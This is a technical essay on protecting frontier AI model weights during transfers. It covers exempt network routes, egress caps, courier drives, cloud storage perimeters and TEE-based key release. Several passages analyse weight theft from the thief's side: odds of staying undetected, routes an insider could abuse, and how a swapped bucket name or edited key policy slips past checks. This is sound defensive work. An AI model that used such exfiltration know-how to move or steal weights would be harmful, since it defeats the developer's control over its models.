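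Here *p* is the chance of detection on any one day and *T* is the length of the theft in days. If *p* is 5%, the thief has about a 36% chance of finishing undetected in the 20 days that the cap imposes, and a chance above 99.9% in the 160 seconds that the exempt route takes. The formula assumes a constant rate of detection, so it overstates the thief's chances on a route where an unapproved transfer triggers an immediate block.

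Legitimate traffic also helps hide a theft. The example's backup route carries 14 TB a day, so one more copy of the weights would raise that day's volume by only 14%. On the reinforcement learning route, an extra 2 TB snapshot would be the same size as the ones the trainer already sends about every four days. Because these jobs run unattended, their credentials are in place at all hours.

However, the routes are few and the developer knows them. The example's inventory has about 16 routes with five owners. If each of the ten inference sites ran 50 copies of the model, the weights would be in memory in 500 places, and a thief could attack any of them without touching a transfer job. Every legitimate bulk transfer also has a cause that the developer can look up, such as a release or a scheduled backup, so an unauthorized transfer is easier to recognise than ordinary-looking use of a stolen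 password. But the developer has to check for that cause before the transfer starts, because 160 seconds is too short for an investigation.

The MOVEit case shows that thieves will repeatedly attack transfer software when doing so is profitable, but it is a poor guide to how often they would succeed against an AI developer. MOVEit servers were reachable from the internet and thousands of organisations used the product, so one flaw exposed many victims at once. A developer's internal transfer service may not be reachable from the internet, and breaching it would yield only one victim. A developer loses some of this advantage if it uses a common commercial product.

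Theft by an insider might be easier still. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats outside ordinary computer security, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. In 2025 Anthropic put "sophisticated" insiders outside the scope of its security standard, and defined them to include anyone who had persistent access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Engineers who run a transfer service could fall within that definition, and their job would give them both insider access and use of the exempt route.

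A thief could also use the capped route. If the example's model still worked after the sixteenfold compression that *Aggressive Compression* achieved with a small model, a copy would pass under the cap in about 30 hours. At the same 5% daily chance of detection, the thief would finish undetected about 94% of the time. The exempt route would still be faster, but its advantage would be much smaller.

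The evidence suggests that the easiest way to steal a model depends on the access the thief already has. A thief who already controls machines in the enclave would probably find a badly governed exempt route the easiest way to get the weights out. For an insider who runs that route, it may be the easiest way to carry out the whole theft. An outsider who has not yet got in may find a running server, a supplier or a forgotten backup an easier target.

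Public cases cannot settle this question. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and it cited reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both leaks came from recipients of the weights, so neither is a known theft of a closed frontier model through a hijacked transfer. RAND's count stops in 2024 and may be incomplete even for that period, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

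## Removing transfers and carrying weights on physical media

A closed route needs no approver or alarm, and no thief can use it. The developer in the example has about 16 exempt routes, many of which exist because someone wanted a copy of the model closer to the people or chips that use it. For each route in the inventory, a reviewer can ask what would stop working without it, and whether that work could be done where the weights already are. If a full copy still has to leave the enclave, the developer can send it on an encrypted drive instead of over the network.

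### Closing routes

Releases to inference sites account for ten of the 16 routes. If the developer served the same customers from three larger sites, it would have three release routes to protect, and each release would move 6 TB instead of 20 TB. Some customers would be farther from a site, but the added delay matters little for text. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a site 10,000 km from a customer adds about a tenth of a second to each exchange. Finding enough power and chips is harder at three sites than at ten, and an outage at one of the three would remove a third of the fleet instead of a tenth.

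The developer could also run inference inside the enclave, beside the weight store. Releases would then stay in the enclave, but the cap would have to rise to let out every answer to a customer. If it rose to Rinberg's rough figure of 1 TB of text a day, a thief could remove the model ten times faster than under the present cap, though still far more slowly than over an exempt link. Compressing the text tenfold, as Rinberg and colleagues did, would allow the cap to return to 100 GB a day, but leave no room for other traffic.

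Moving the reinforcement learning workers into the trainer's enclave removes another outbound transfer of weights. The main drawback is again that the enclave needs space for more chips. Generating attempts can take up most of the time in each training step, so the workers may need a large share of the computing power.

Weights are often copied to a second site so that a research team can run or adjust the model. The cap applies only to outbound data, so the team can instead send its code and data to the site that holds the weights and take away only the results. Greenblatt's Redwood Research post suggests giving researchers servers in an intermediate data centre next to the one that holds the weights. Both centres would have upload limits, but much research data never needs to leave the site and so wouldn't count towards the intermediate centre's limit. He would also subsidise outside customers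 to work there if they used the model heavily and needed to take little data away.

Thiergart and colleagues would put systems that need large volumes of model data inside the enclave. To save bandwidth, the enclave can process other results before they leave, for example by combining them or removing the model's intermediate reasoning. A strong model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out.

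These arrangements slow research. The draft standard bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so an engineer cannot change a line and immediately see the result. All code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. RAND warns that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights, which RAND's third security level would not permit.

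Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, that persuading engineers to live near remote data centres would be "extremely hard to pull off". The draft doesn't require them to move. Staff can work from an office elsewhere, such as in San Francisco, over an encrypted link to systems outside the enclave. But the office must meet the same physical standards as the data centre, including a ban on wireless devices.

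### How many copies to keep

Closing routes also reduces the number of places that hold weights. RAND advises developers to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, and calls this "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". This advice is part of its second security level, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professional attackers. The third level allows a small number of centrally managed locations, such as one each for training, research and production. Researchers cannot make their own copies, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights.

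Fewer copies are easier to guard and easier to lose. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of destruction and a 1% chance of theft in a year, and that these events are independent. With *n* copies:

chance of losing every copy = 0.01ⁿ

chance that a thief gets at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Copies | Chance of losing them all in a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |
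| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3.0% |
| 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 6.8% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any small risks of this kind. The second copy makes a total loss far less likely. Each further copy adds about as much theft risk as the last, but reduces a chance of total loss that is already small.

Copies are seldom independent in practice. The example's seven daily backups share one building and one scheduler's account, so a single fire or stolen password could affect all of them. Keeping seven helps if a fault corrupts the training run and nobody notices for several days, because the developer can return to an earlier state. A developer that normally notices such faults within two days could keep three backups and reduce the off-site store from 98 TB to 42 TB. Once training has finished and the developer no longer needs the optimizer's data,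 one 2 TB copy of the weights can replace the 14 TB checkpoints.

Keeping backups inside the enclave removes two more routes, the daily backup and the restoration path. A separate room with its own power and fire suppression would protect the backups from a failed disk or a small fire, but not from a flood that reaches the whole site or an attacker who controls the enclave and wants to destroy the model. Putting them in a second enclave elsewhere protects against both, as long as no single administrator can erase the copies at both sites. The developer then has to guard the second site to the same standard and find a way to move the data there.

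A backup is also useless without its decryption key. At its fifth and highest security level, RAND would allow no way to recover a lost key, so a developer that lost the key would lose the data for good. RAND says that security rules at that level should hold even while a system is down. A developer that accepts those rules needs to rehearse restoring a backup, because it could not relax the rules during an emergency.

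### The strictest published rule

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the strictest published rule for moving weights between sites. It is written as a supplement to a US government catalogue of security controls, and the rule appears under two of its entries. Under SC-7(21), which covers isolating parts of a system, the draft confines each weight enclave to a single physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit must be made on encrypted physical media.

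SC-7(10), on preventing data theft, calls for hardware to restrict the outbound rate, so the limit should hold even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices. The draft gives no number and tells each developer to choose a rate that makes theft of the weights infeasible within an acceptable time, given the model's size and the attackers it expects. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and requires other controls where they are not.

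RAND does suggest numbers for its fourth and fifth levels. At the fourth, the limit for all network connections combined might be 5% of the weights' size per year. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, which the example's cap allows in one day. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to take a full copy. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed sharply over such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive.

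At the fifth level, RAND proposes that no more than 50 GB a month may leave an isolated network by any means, including drives and paper. Each storage device taken out could hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 20 GB in the example. RAND would let the full weights out only inside a sealed, tamper-resistant device that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. In 2024, it knew of no such device. The draft standard's encrypted drives are more practical today, but they give less protection because anyone with the drive and its key has the model.

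The draft is meant for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best models would earn more from internal work than from customers. Because the draft forbids connections to outside networks, a developer could not use the protected systems to answer the public over the internet. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at this level as an open question. If the developer in the example followed the draft, it could close all ten release routes, but it would have to withdraw the model from its customers. It could still offer them a weaker model that it had decided did not need this protection.

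The draft dates from March 2026. An online copy from the SL5 Task Force (2026), the non-profit effort that produces it, is marked as updated on 4 June 2026 but is still version 0.1. Its *security architecture* page still lists the physical bandwidth limit. The text can evidently change without a new version number, so a designer who relies on the other clauses should check their current wording.

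### The courier's rate

Greenblatt had suggested a similar arrangement two years earlier. If training and inference are distinct phases, he wrote, a developer could train the model in a separate data centre with even tighter upload limits, then physically carry the finished weights to the inference site. He didn't specify how to carry them, saying only that the method should suit something very valuable and physically tiny.

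A courier can carry a lot of data for the time a journey takes:

average rate = data carried ÷ journey time

A 2 TB model contains 16 trillion bits. Spread over the 86,400 seconds of a 24-hour trip, that is about 185 megabits a second, or 20 times the example's cap.

| What the courier carries | Size | Average rate over 24 hours | How often the example needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the weights in reinforcement learning | 32 GB | 3 megabits a second | Every four hours |
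| Finished model | 2 TB | 185 megabits a second | About monthly, for each site |
| Gradients from one training site | 4 TB | 370 megabits a second | At every exchange |
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 1.3 gigabits a second | Daily |

Copying the data onto and off the drives adds to the journey time. At 1 GB a second, a 14 TB checkpoint takes almost four hours to write and the same to read, which reduces the average transfer rate to about 1 gigabit a second. Splitting the checkpoint across four drives and copying in parallel cuts each stage to about an hour.

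Monthly releases can wait a day. Daily backups can too, since a drive can leave each day while the previous one is still in transit. If a fire destroyed the enclave, the developer would lose roughly a day's training. It would then need another day to bring the latest backup to wherever training resumed.

Carrying weights on a drive takes too long for frequent updates. A larger drive raises the average transfer rate, but its contents are still a day old on arrival. A drive could easily carry 32 GB, but at six training steps a day, the reinforcement learning workers would receive every update at least six steps late.

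The number of journeys also matters, because a drive could be lost on any of them. Monthly releases to ten sites and a daily backup would need 485 deliveries a year. With three sites and a weekly backup, the total would fall to 88, but the developer could then lose a week of training in a fire.

If the developer also closed the replication and reinforcement learning routes, the only exempt network routes left would be the two that serve the partner. A thief could still use one of them to get around the cap. The cap would force a theft over the network to take 20 days only if the developer closed the partner routes too or moved those deliveries to physical media.

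### What a courier route needs

A thief who controls the enclave's computers from another country needs someone on site to take a drive, and an encrypted drive is of little use to him without the key. But drives do go missing. RAND's examples of security failures include a 2017 BBC report about a USB stick said to contain Heathrow Airport security files.

Thiergart and colleagues require "appropriate physical safeguards" for the media but don't list them. They require two authorized people to be present at all times in the areas that house the protected systems, and the same rule makes sense during transport. A courier travelling alone could copy the drive, swap it or be forced to hand it over, with no witness.

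A release to one site could start at a writing station inside the enclave, the only machine able to write to removable drives. The station encrypts the weights and records the drive's serial number and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Two people seal the drive in a tamper-evident case and sign the custody record. The record travels with the drive, and each handover adds a time, a seal number and two signatures.

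The developer sends the key separately from the drive. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so it can go over the capped network once the receiving site confirms that the right drive has arrived with its seal intact. The receiving site decrypts the file, checks the hash and loads the weights into its store. Two people then destroy the drive and record its destruction. RAND recommends easy-to-destroy media for the small amounts of data that may leave its isolated network, and such media would be useful here too.

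Destroying the drive also means that nothing returns to the training enclave. A reused drive could pick up malicious software at the receiving site and carry it back. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that covers 15 years of state efforts to cross air gaps, the physical separations between protected systems and outside networks. A drive could also carry malicious software to the receiving site, which should therefore open each drive on an isolated machine that accepts only the expected weight files.

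An insider could write the weights to two drives and declare only one. The enclave's network meter would not register either copy, so the writing station has to log every copy, and someone other than its operator has to count the blank drives. If a drive is missing, the developer should treat it as a possible theft even though the drive is encrypted, because whoever has it can wait for the key to leak.

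### Training across several sites

The main objection to the draft's rule is that it might make training one model at several sites impossible. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may prove infeasible or need very different methods. They offer one speculative possibility, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

Carrying drives between sites could work in the example. At six steps a day, each site would train alone for six steps between daily exchanges, and Miahi and Belilovsky's method already lets sites train for several steps between exchanges. But the drives also spend a day in transit. The sites could wait for them, leaving the chips idle about half the time, or keep training and merge changes that are at least six steps out of date. The draft reports no test of either option. Pretraining, in which a model first learns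 from a large body of text, usually takes far more steps in a day, so the sites' copies of the model would diverge much more between deliveries.

Sending less data over the network helps only if the cap is fairly loose. Even a compressed exchange would use more than two days of the allowance in the example. Under RAND's fourth-level figure of 100 GB a year, the same exchange would take more than two years.

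The alternative is a fast encrypted link between enclaves. The draft leaves open whether a long-distance link could be safe from the most capable states, even with several approved encryption devices in series. It calls for evidence, which may change its requirements.

There is a reasonable case for allowing such links. Both ends would be enclaves, so a thief who sent the weights from one to the other would still have to get them out of the second. The draft already relies on encrypted links between sites to carry research data and model outputs, which it also treats as critical assets. A courier route has weaknesses too, including the people who handle the drives.

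The case against direct high-bandwidth links between enclaves is that a single failure could expose too much. If the encryption fails on a 100-gigabit link that carries the whole model, an eavesdropper can record a full copy within minutes, whereas a capped link would leak data only slowly. A state could also record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it years later if it obtained a key or found a flaw, although a model stolen that late might have lost much of its value. A direct connection would also let an attacker who had taken over one enclave attack the other.

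The choice depends on which attackers the developer expects. Against criminal groups, a well-encrypted link between two equally secure enclaves seems adequate, and giving up multi-site training would be hard to justify. The draft leaves open whether the link would hold against the most capable states. A developer that wants that level of protection should plan to train each model at one site, unless it can show that its training method still works when exchanges between sites are a day or more apart.

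## Fixing where the weights can go and where they can be decrypted

Whether the weights travel on a drive or over a link, the developer needs to ensure that only the intended recipient can use them. Destination pinning can apply to the network path, the storage account that receives the files, the machine that loads them and the key that decrypts them. The first three restrictions help keep copies from reaching the wrong place, and control of the key makes any copy that still ends up there unusable.

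### The network path

A dedicated circuit is a private line between two buildings, so a thief who edits a transfer job cannot use it to reach a third. On a shared network, the developer can use an allowlist, a firewall rule that permits traffic only to listed addresses. For the example's route to inference site 1, the list would contain only the address of the site's model store.

An inline encryptor adds protection against someone who taps or misroutes the line. It encrypts everything passing through it, and only a matching device at the other end can decrypt the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryptors from different suppliers, connected in series, at each connection between facilities, so that a flaw in one company's firmware or key handling doesn't expose the data. Each encryptor must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices.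 The draft also requires hardened, alarmed conduit for any cable that carries enclave traffic out of the protected area, whereas standard rules for US classified facilities require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

Encryptors of this kind block all traffic when they fail, which is safe but inconvenient. If each device were down 0.1% of the time, a link with two at each end would be down for about 35 hours a year. Monthly releases and daily backups could tolerate that, but a site that depended on the link for reinforcement learning updates would lose several training steps in each long outage. The draft lists backup arrangements for failed encryptors as an open question.

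Several parties can change the path. Network engineers edit the firewall's list, the telecoms carrier decides where a circuit ends, and whoever manages the encryptors' keys can pair the encryptors with a new device. Even if none of them makes a mistake, the path determines only which building or network address the weights reach. That is enough for a circuit to the developer's own site, but not for a delivery to a public cloud.

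### Why a cloud storage address doesn't identify the recipient

Cloud providers store files in buckets, each belonging to a customer's account, and many customers' buckets share the same service addresses. If a firewall lets the release service connect to one of those addresses, it can reach other customers' buckets as well as the developer's.

Suppose one of the ten sites in the example receives its weights in a cloud bucket. If someone changes the bucket name in the transfer job to that of a bucket in another account, the 2 TB still goes to an approved address over the usual link in the usual 160 seconds. The firewall's log would look the same as for a genuine delivery.

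A private connection to the cloud provider doesn't by itself limit where the weights can go. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers can send storage traffic through a "VPC endpoint", which connects their isolated part of the cloud to Amazon's S3 storage service without using the public internet. But AWS's *Controlling access from VPC endpoints with bucket policies* explains that endpoints "change only how requests are routed", and that S3's public addresses continue to work. cloudonaut's *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?*, a practitioner's blog post, points out that by default an endpoint permits access to any S3 bucket, including buckets owned by someone else.

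AWS's *Preventing data exfiltration in a private VPC* gives steps to stop users from copying data from secure buckets to buckets in their own accounts. The customer has to attach an endpoint policy that lists the accounts whose buckets the endpoint may reach.

A developer with several sites may have many endpoints to check. AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3* says the free type works only in the region where the customer created it. It also does not accept traffic from the customer's own buildings, so an enclave in the developer's own data centre would need the paid type. A reviewer should read the policy on every endpoint, because one left on the default setting would still allow transfers to any bucket.

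### Pinning the storage account

AWS's broader approach, which it calls a data perimeter, is a set of rules about which identities, storage and networks may be used together. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* lists the type of policy that enforces each rule. The last column of the table below applies four of those rules to the example.

| Rule | Where the developer sets it | What it would block |
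|---|---|---|
| The developer's identities can reach only trusted storage | Service control policy, which limits identities | The release service's account writing to an outsider's bucket |
| Only trusted storage is reachable from the developer's network | Endpoint policy, which limits the network | Someone inside the network using an outsider's login to write to that outsider's bucket |
| The developer's identities work only from expected networks | Service control policy | Use of a stolen release credential from elsewhere |
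| The developer's storage accepts requests only from expected networks | Resource control policy, which limits storage | A request for the staging bucket from elsewhere, even with a valid login |

The rules on identities and on the network overlap, but the developer needs both. A service control policy has no effect on an identity from another company's account. An endpoint policy covers that case because it applies regardless of who makes the request, as AWS explains in a blog post.

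The AWS Storage Blog gives an example endpoint policy that combines the conditions, allowing reading and writing only if the requester belongs to the customer's organisation and a named account owns the bucket. A developer can instead use the condition *aws:ResourceOrgID* to allow buckets owned by any account in its organisation. That is easier to maintain but too broad for weights, because a large company's organisation may include test accounts and accounts that individual teams control. The narrower condition, *aws:ResourceAccount*, accepts only the accounts that the developer lists, which can include a partner's account outside the organisation.

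Perimeters usually have exceptions. AWS's *Deny access to Amazon S3 resources outside your account* gives a sample policy blocking access to storage outside a listed account, except when AWS Data Exchange, an Amazon service, performs the operation. The exception keeps Data Exchange working, but a developer that never uses that service for weights should leave the exception out. Any exception that could allow the transfer of a whole model should be recorded in the exception register.

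A replication rule tells a cloud storage service to copy every new file in a bucket to another bucket automatically. The provider makes the copy within its own systems, so the files may never pass through the customer's endpoint, and a policy there may have no effect. The developer should therefore limit who can create replication rules and which accounts can be targets. It can test the limit on targets by trying to replicate a harmless file to an account that isn't allowed.

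Cloud organisation administrators set service control policies, network administrators set endpoint policies, and bucket owners set bucket policies. An administrator with rights over all three could remove the perimeter without anyone else's involvement, so the developer needs a separate rule about who may change a pinned destination.

Even a complete perimeter only determines which account receives the files. Databricks, which runs data systems on several clouds, warns in *Data exfiltration protection* that network controls alone do not stop authorized users from misusing their access. The developer also needs to control which machine opens the files and what that machine runs.

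### Pinning the machine

Mutual authentication requires both machines in a connection to prove their identity, whereas most internet connections require only the server to do so. Each machine has a private key and a certificate that links the key to the machine's name. The example's release service would send weights only to a machine that holds the key for "model store, site 1". That store would accept files only from the release service, which makes it harder for an attacker to send the site an altered model.

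An ordinary private key is a small file, and anyone who copies it can impersonate the machine it identifies. A key built into a chip is much harder to copy. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a signing key that the company fixes in each GPU during manufacturing and never exposes to software, firmware or the host computer. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators in a weight enclave to use such keys to authenticate each other before they exchange data, without having to trust their host computers.

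Anyone who issues certificates or edits the list of accepted devices can approve a new machine. That list will change often in a large fleet, because technicians replace faulty GPUs. Someone could hide an unauthorized device among the genuine replacements.

Mutual authentication has two gaps. When the destination is a shared cloud service, its certificate identifies the provider, not the customer who owns the bucket. And a genuine machine can be running malicious software. The developer can close both gaps by encrypting the weights before they leave and withholding the key until it has proof of what the final machine is running.

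### Releasing the key, step by step

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), describes the main published design. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. It also uses a key service, which stores decryption keys and controls their release. At one site in the example, a release would work as follows.

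1. A machine in the weight enclave creates a 256-bit key, encrypts the 2 TB of weights with it and stores the key in the key service.
2. The transfer service sends the encrypted files to the site. It never has the key.
3. A server at the site starts an approved program inside a TEE. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
4. The server's hardware computes hashes of the program and the software beneath it. These hashes are called measurements. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurements and the temporary public key.
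5. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the measurements match an approved list. It also checks that the device is one of those assigned to the site.
6. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.
7. The program uses its temporary private key to recover the weights' key, then decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

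The host computer carries all the messages between the TEE and the key service, so designers have to assume that an attacker can read and alter them. Putting the temporary public key inside the signed document prevents the attacker from substituting another key. The attacker can copy the key service's reply but cannot decrypt it without the private key, which never leaves the TEE.

In envelope encryption, a common variation, the key that decrypts the weights travels with the files, encrypted with a second key that the key service holds. The receiving program sends the encrypted key to the service, which decrypts it and returns it in the form described in step 6.

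The developer has to check the device's identity in step 5 to control where the machine is, because measurements only show what it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the approved program normally contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect it. A thief might therefore run an exact copy on his own genuine hardware, and the measurements would match. He still could not read the weights directly, but he could query the model and take as long as he wanted to attack the hardware.

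### What a misdirected copy is worth

If someone changes a destination and the earlier checks fail, the recipient gets 2 TB of encrypted data. Without the key, the files are useless, because nobody can feasibly try all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys.

A misdirected copy is still a security incident because its key could leak later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that advances in codebreaking or quantum computing could also expose the weights. The developer can reduce the risk from a leaked key by using a different key for each site and each version of the model, and destroying that key when the site retires the version. Any stray copy encrypted with it then stays unreadable unless someone breaks the cipher or has already copied the key.

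The white paper also cautions that the weights may exceed the amount of data that one key can safely encrypt. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can handle only about 69 GB in a single message, so the example's weights would need at least 30 messages. Each message needs a different starting value because using the same one twice with one key weakens the protection, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

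### The key service as a target

Encrypting the weights moves much of the risk from a large file to a 32-byte key. At the cap's average rate, the weights take 20 days to leave the enclave, but the key would take about 28 millionths of a second. A thief who had already obtained the encrypted files could then decrypt the whole model.

An attacker may not need to copy the key, because anyone who can edit the policy on who may use it can effectively read the weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, a developer keeps both its encrypted weights and its key service with one cloud provider. An attacker takes over the developer's administrator account and edits the policy to give himself permission to decrypt. The encryption and the hardware at the receiving site both work as designed, but neither stops the theft.

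The white paper compares three places to put the key service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the developer's account | It may already support attestation | The provider, or someone who takes over the account, could get around the policy |
| A server that the developer owns | An attacker cannot change the policy through the cloud account | The developer must build a secure service, check attestation correctly and protect the connection to it |
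| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the protected environment | The service is hard to build, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key |

A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option and may be good enough if the developer trusts the provider and guards its administrator accounts well. For RAND's two highest security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service effectively has to run inside the TEE. In a transfer between sites, the receiving TEE could create the key pair, and the sending enclave could check the receiving TEE's attestation and encrypt the weights for it. The developer would then have no central store of keys to defend, but it would have to encrypt the files, or at least their key, separately for each recipient.

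Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt weights. This suits backups better than inference, since backup keys could stay offline between the quarterly tests unless a failure forced a restoration. If 500 copies of the model are running inference and each restarts once a month, the key service has to handle about 17 requests a day. The developer could group planned restarts into short periods, but a copy that restarted unexpectedly would have to wait for the next period unless someone brought the service online.

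Whenever the developer replaces an approved program because of a flaw, it has to remove the old version's measurements from the policy's list of approved measurements. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw after the key arrives. The service also has to reject programs running in debug mode, because an operator can read their memory. It should log every request so that the developer can match each one to a delivery or a restart.

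Matching measurements prove that the program is the approved one, not that it is safe. An attacker who controls the computer that builds the program can insert code that leaks the weights, and the developer may approve the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties inspect the source code and that the build be reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. A second team can then build the program independently and compare the files. The program only loads and runs a model, so one version can serve many models and the approved list should rarely change.

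### What current hardware can do

Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. The host computer would pass the encrypted files along without being able to read them. Current NVIDIA hardware doesn't work this way. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs requires an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE containing a whole operating system. The virtual machine receives the decryption key, and the data then travels to the GPU under a second layer of encryption.

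The developer therefore has to trust the processor and everything in the virtual machine as well as the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced how the open-source drivers for NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, communicate with its closed components. They warn that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. Researchers have found several flaws in both Intel's and AMD's protection for virtual machines, some of which need firmware updates. A key service should therefore check firmware versions and refuse machines that lack the fixes.

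NVIDIA's system is also hard for outsiders to verify. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University found that most of its components are closed, and they had to infer what several of them do from patents and intercepted messages. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. They tested only one GPU at a time because their machine did not support confidential computing across several.

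Large models need several GPUs, and how well the links between them are protected depends on the GPU generation. On Hopper, NVIDIA supports a mode that joins eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine but leaves traffic between them unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed that encryption to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs.

Eight H100s with 80 GB of memory each have 640 GB in total, which is enough for the 500 GB version of the example's model but leaves little room for anything else. The 2 TB version would need at least 25 GPUs spread over four servers. The connections between servers would fall outside the eight-GPU boundary, so the developer would have to protect them separately. Jain and colleagues point out that a single machine or accelerator without confidential computing breaks the chain of protection.

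NVIDIA says its next generation extends the boundary to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. That would remove the eight-GPU limit for the example's model. However, this claim comes from the vendor, and the independent study by Gu and colleagues covers only the older H100.

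Thiergart and colleagues list further gaps between Blackwell and their draft standard. Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to do both itself. Current systems also don't prevent an attacker from combining individually approved operations to move data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware accept only an approved sequence of operations, or merging operations into larger units that experts have checked for leaks. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as evidence that an accelerator can work without trusting the processor. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and they urge developers to negotiate with chip makers early because new security features take years to develop.

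Weights are also unencrypted in the GPU's own memory while the model runs. Access controls prevent other software from reading them, but Jain and colleagues explain that encrypting the memory would make every access too slow. They propose adding CloakLM, which scatters the weights around that memory so that a raw copy is harder to reassemble. They say it is meant to make attacks more difficult, and it would not stop someone who controls the serving computer's operating system.

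### How far developers have adopted it

In 2025, Anthropic said that it was researching and building confidential inference, and gave the security of model weights and the privacy of users' data as the two main reasons to adopt it. In the summary of a June 2026 conference talk, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, called confidential computing "the control that protects the control". The summary doesn't include how much of Anthropic's fleet uses it.

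Customers' demand for privacy may speed up adoption. *Security Model*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a hosting service designed to keep a customer's data from anyone who could otherwise read it, including the cloud provider and Cohere itself. A LessWrong forum essay, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, argues that such systems can also protect weights, because a thief would have to break the same protections that guard users' questions. Its author gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. However, a service built for privacy will not necessarily tie weights to particular machines, because its customers mainly want to know that their data is safe on whichever machine handles it.

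### What it costs

In NVIDIA's tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on its Blackwell-generation HGX B300 servers, confidential computing reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with an average of about 3.9%. The tests covered 14 combinations of workload and number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but only two of the 14 tests reached 98% of normal throughput.

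If the example's developer runs 500 copies of its model, it would need about 5 to 41 more to serve the same number of customers. The extra hardware would be expensive, but a company whose main asset is the model could probably tolerate the cost. Jain and colleagues cite earlier estimates that confidential computing adds roughly 10–20% to response times. Those estimates aren't directly comparable with NVIDIA's range, which measures throughput and comes from newer hardware running software that NVIDIA's engineers had tuned.

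NVIDIA's tests cover a model that has already loaded, so they don't measure how long it takes to move 2 TB of weights into the GPUs. NVIDIA does say that encryption slows transfers from the processor to the GPU. A longer load may be acceptable for a monthly release, but it would matter more in reinforcement learning, where workers might load new weights 65 times a day. A developer should therefore measure the loading time before choosing this protection for those workers.

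Debugging also becomes harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU turns off its performance counters in full confidential mode because an observer could use them to infer what the chip is doing. NVIDIA offers a development mode that turns them back on. Engineers can use that mode with a model whose theft the developer could tolerate, while the key service does not release the real weights to any GPU that reports being in development mode.

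### If the receiving site is compromised

Researchers with physical access have broken the security of some trusted hardware. In general, NVIDIA says its design covers basic physical attacks, such as using devices to intercept data on the connections between chips, but treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Gu and colleagues add that opening a modern GPU package to probe its insides is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

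The exclusion of physical attacks matters most for a site in someone else's building. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's advice, RAND's top two security levels require a TEE that resists physical attacks. A developer using current NVIDIA hardware cannot meet that requirement with encryption and attestation alone. The developer also needs guards, locked racks and a way to detect missing or altered machines.

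If an attacker controls only the server's host operating system, a sound TEE should keep the weights secret. He can shut the model down or copy the encrypted files, and he may be able to use the model if the program accepts requests from the host without checking who sent them. If he gets inside the confidential virtual machine, he can read the weights. The main remaining obstacle is then the site's egress limit, which at 1 TB a day would delay him by at least two days.

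| Failure | Layer that answers it | What remains if the receiving site is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the destination | The path and account rules block the transfer. If they fail, the key service refuses the wrong machine. | The thief is already at the approved destination, so he has no need to change it. |
| Someone misuses a transfer account | The account rules limit where it can send files and from which networks it works. | The thief may be able to request extra deliveries to the site that look legitimate. |
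| The transfer software has a flaw | The software carries only encrypted files and never has the key. | The thief can keep the encrypted files and try to obtain the key at the site. |
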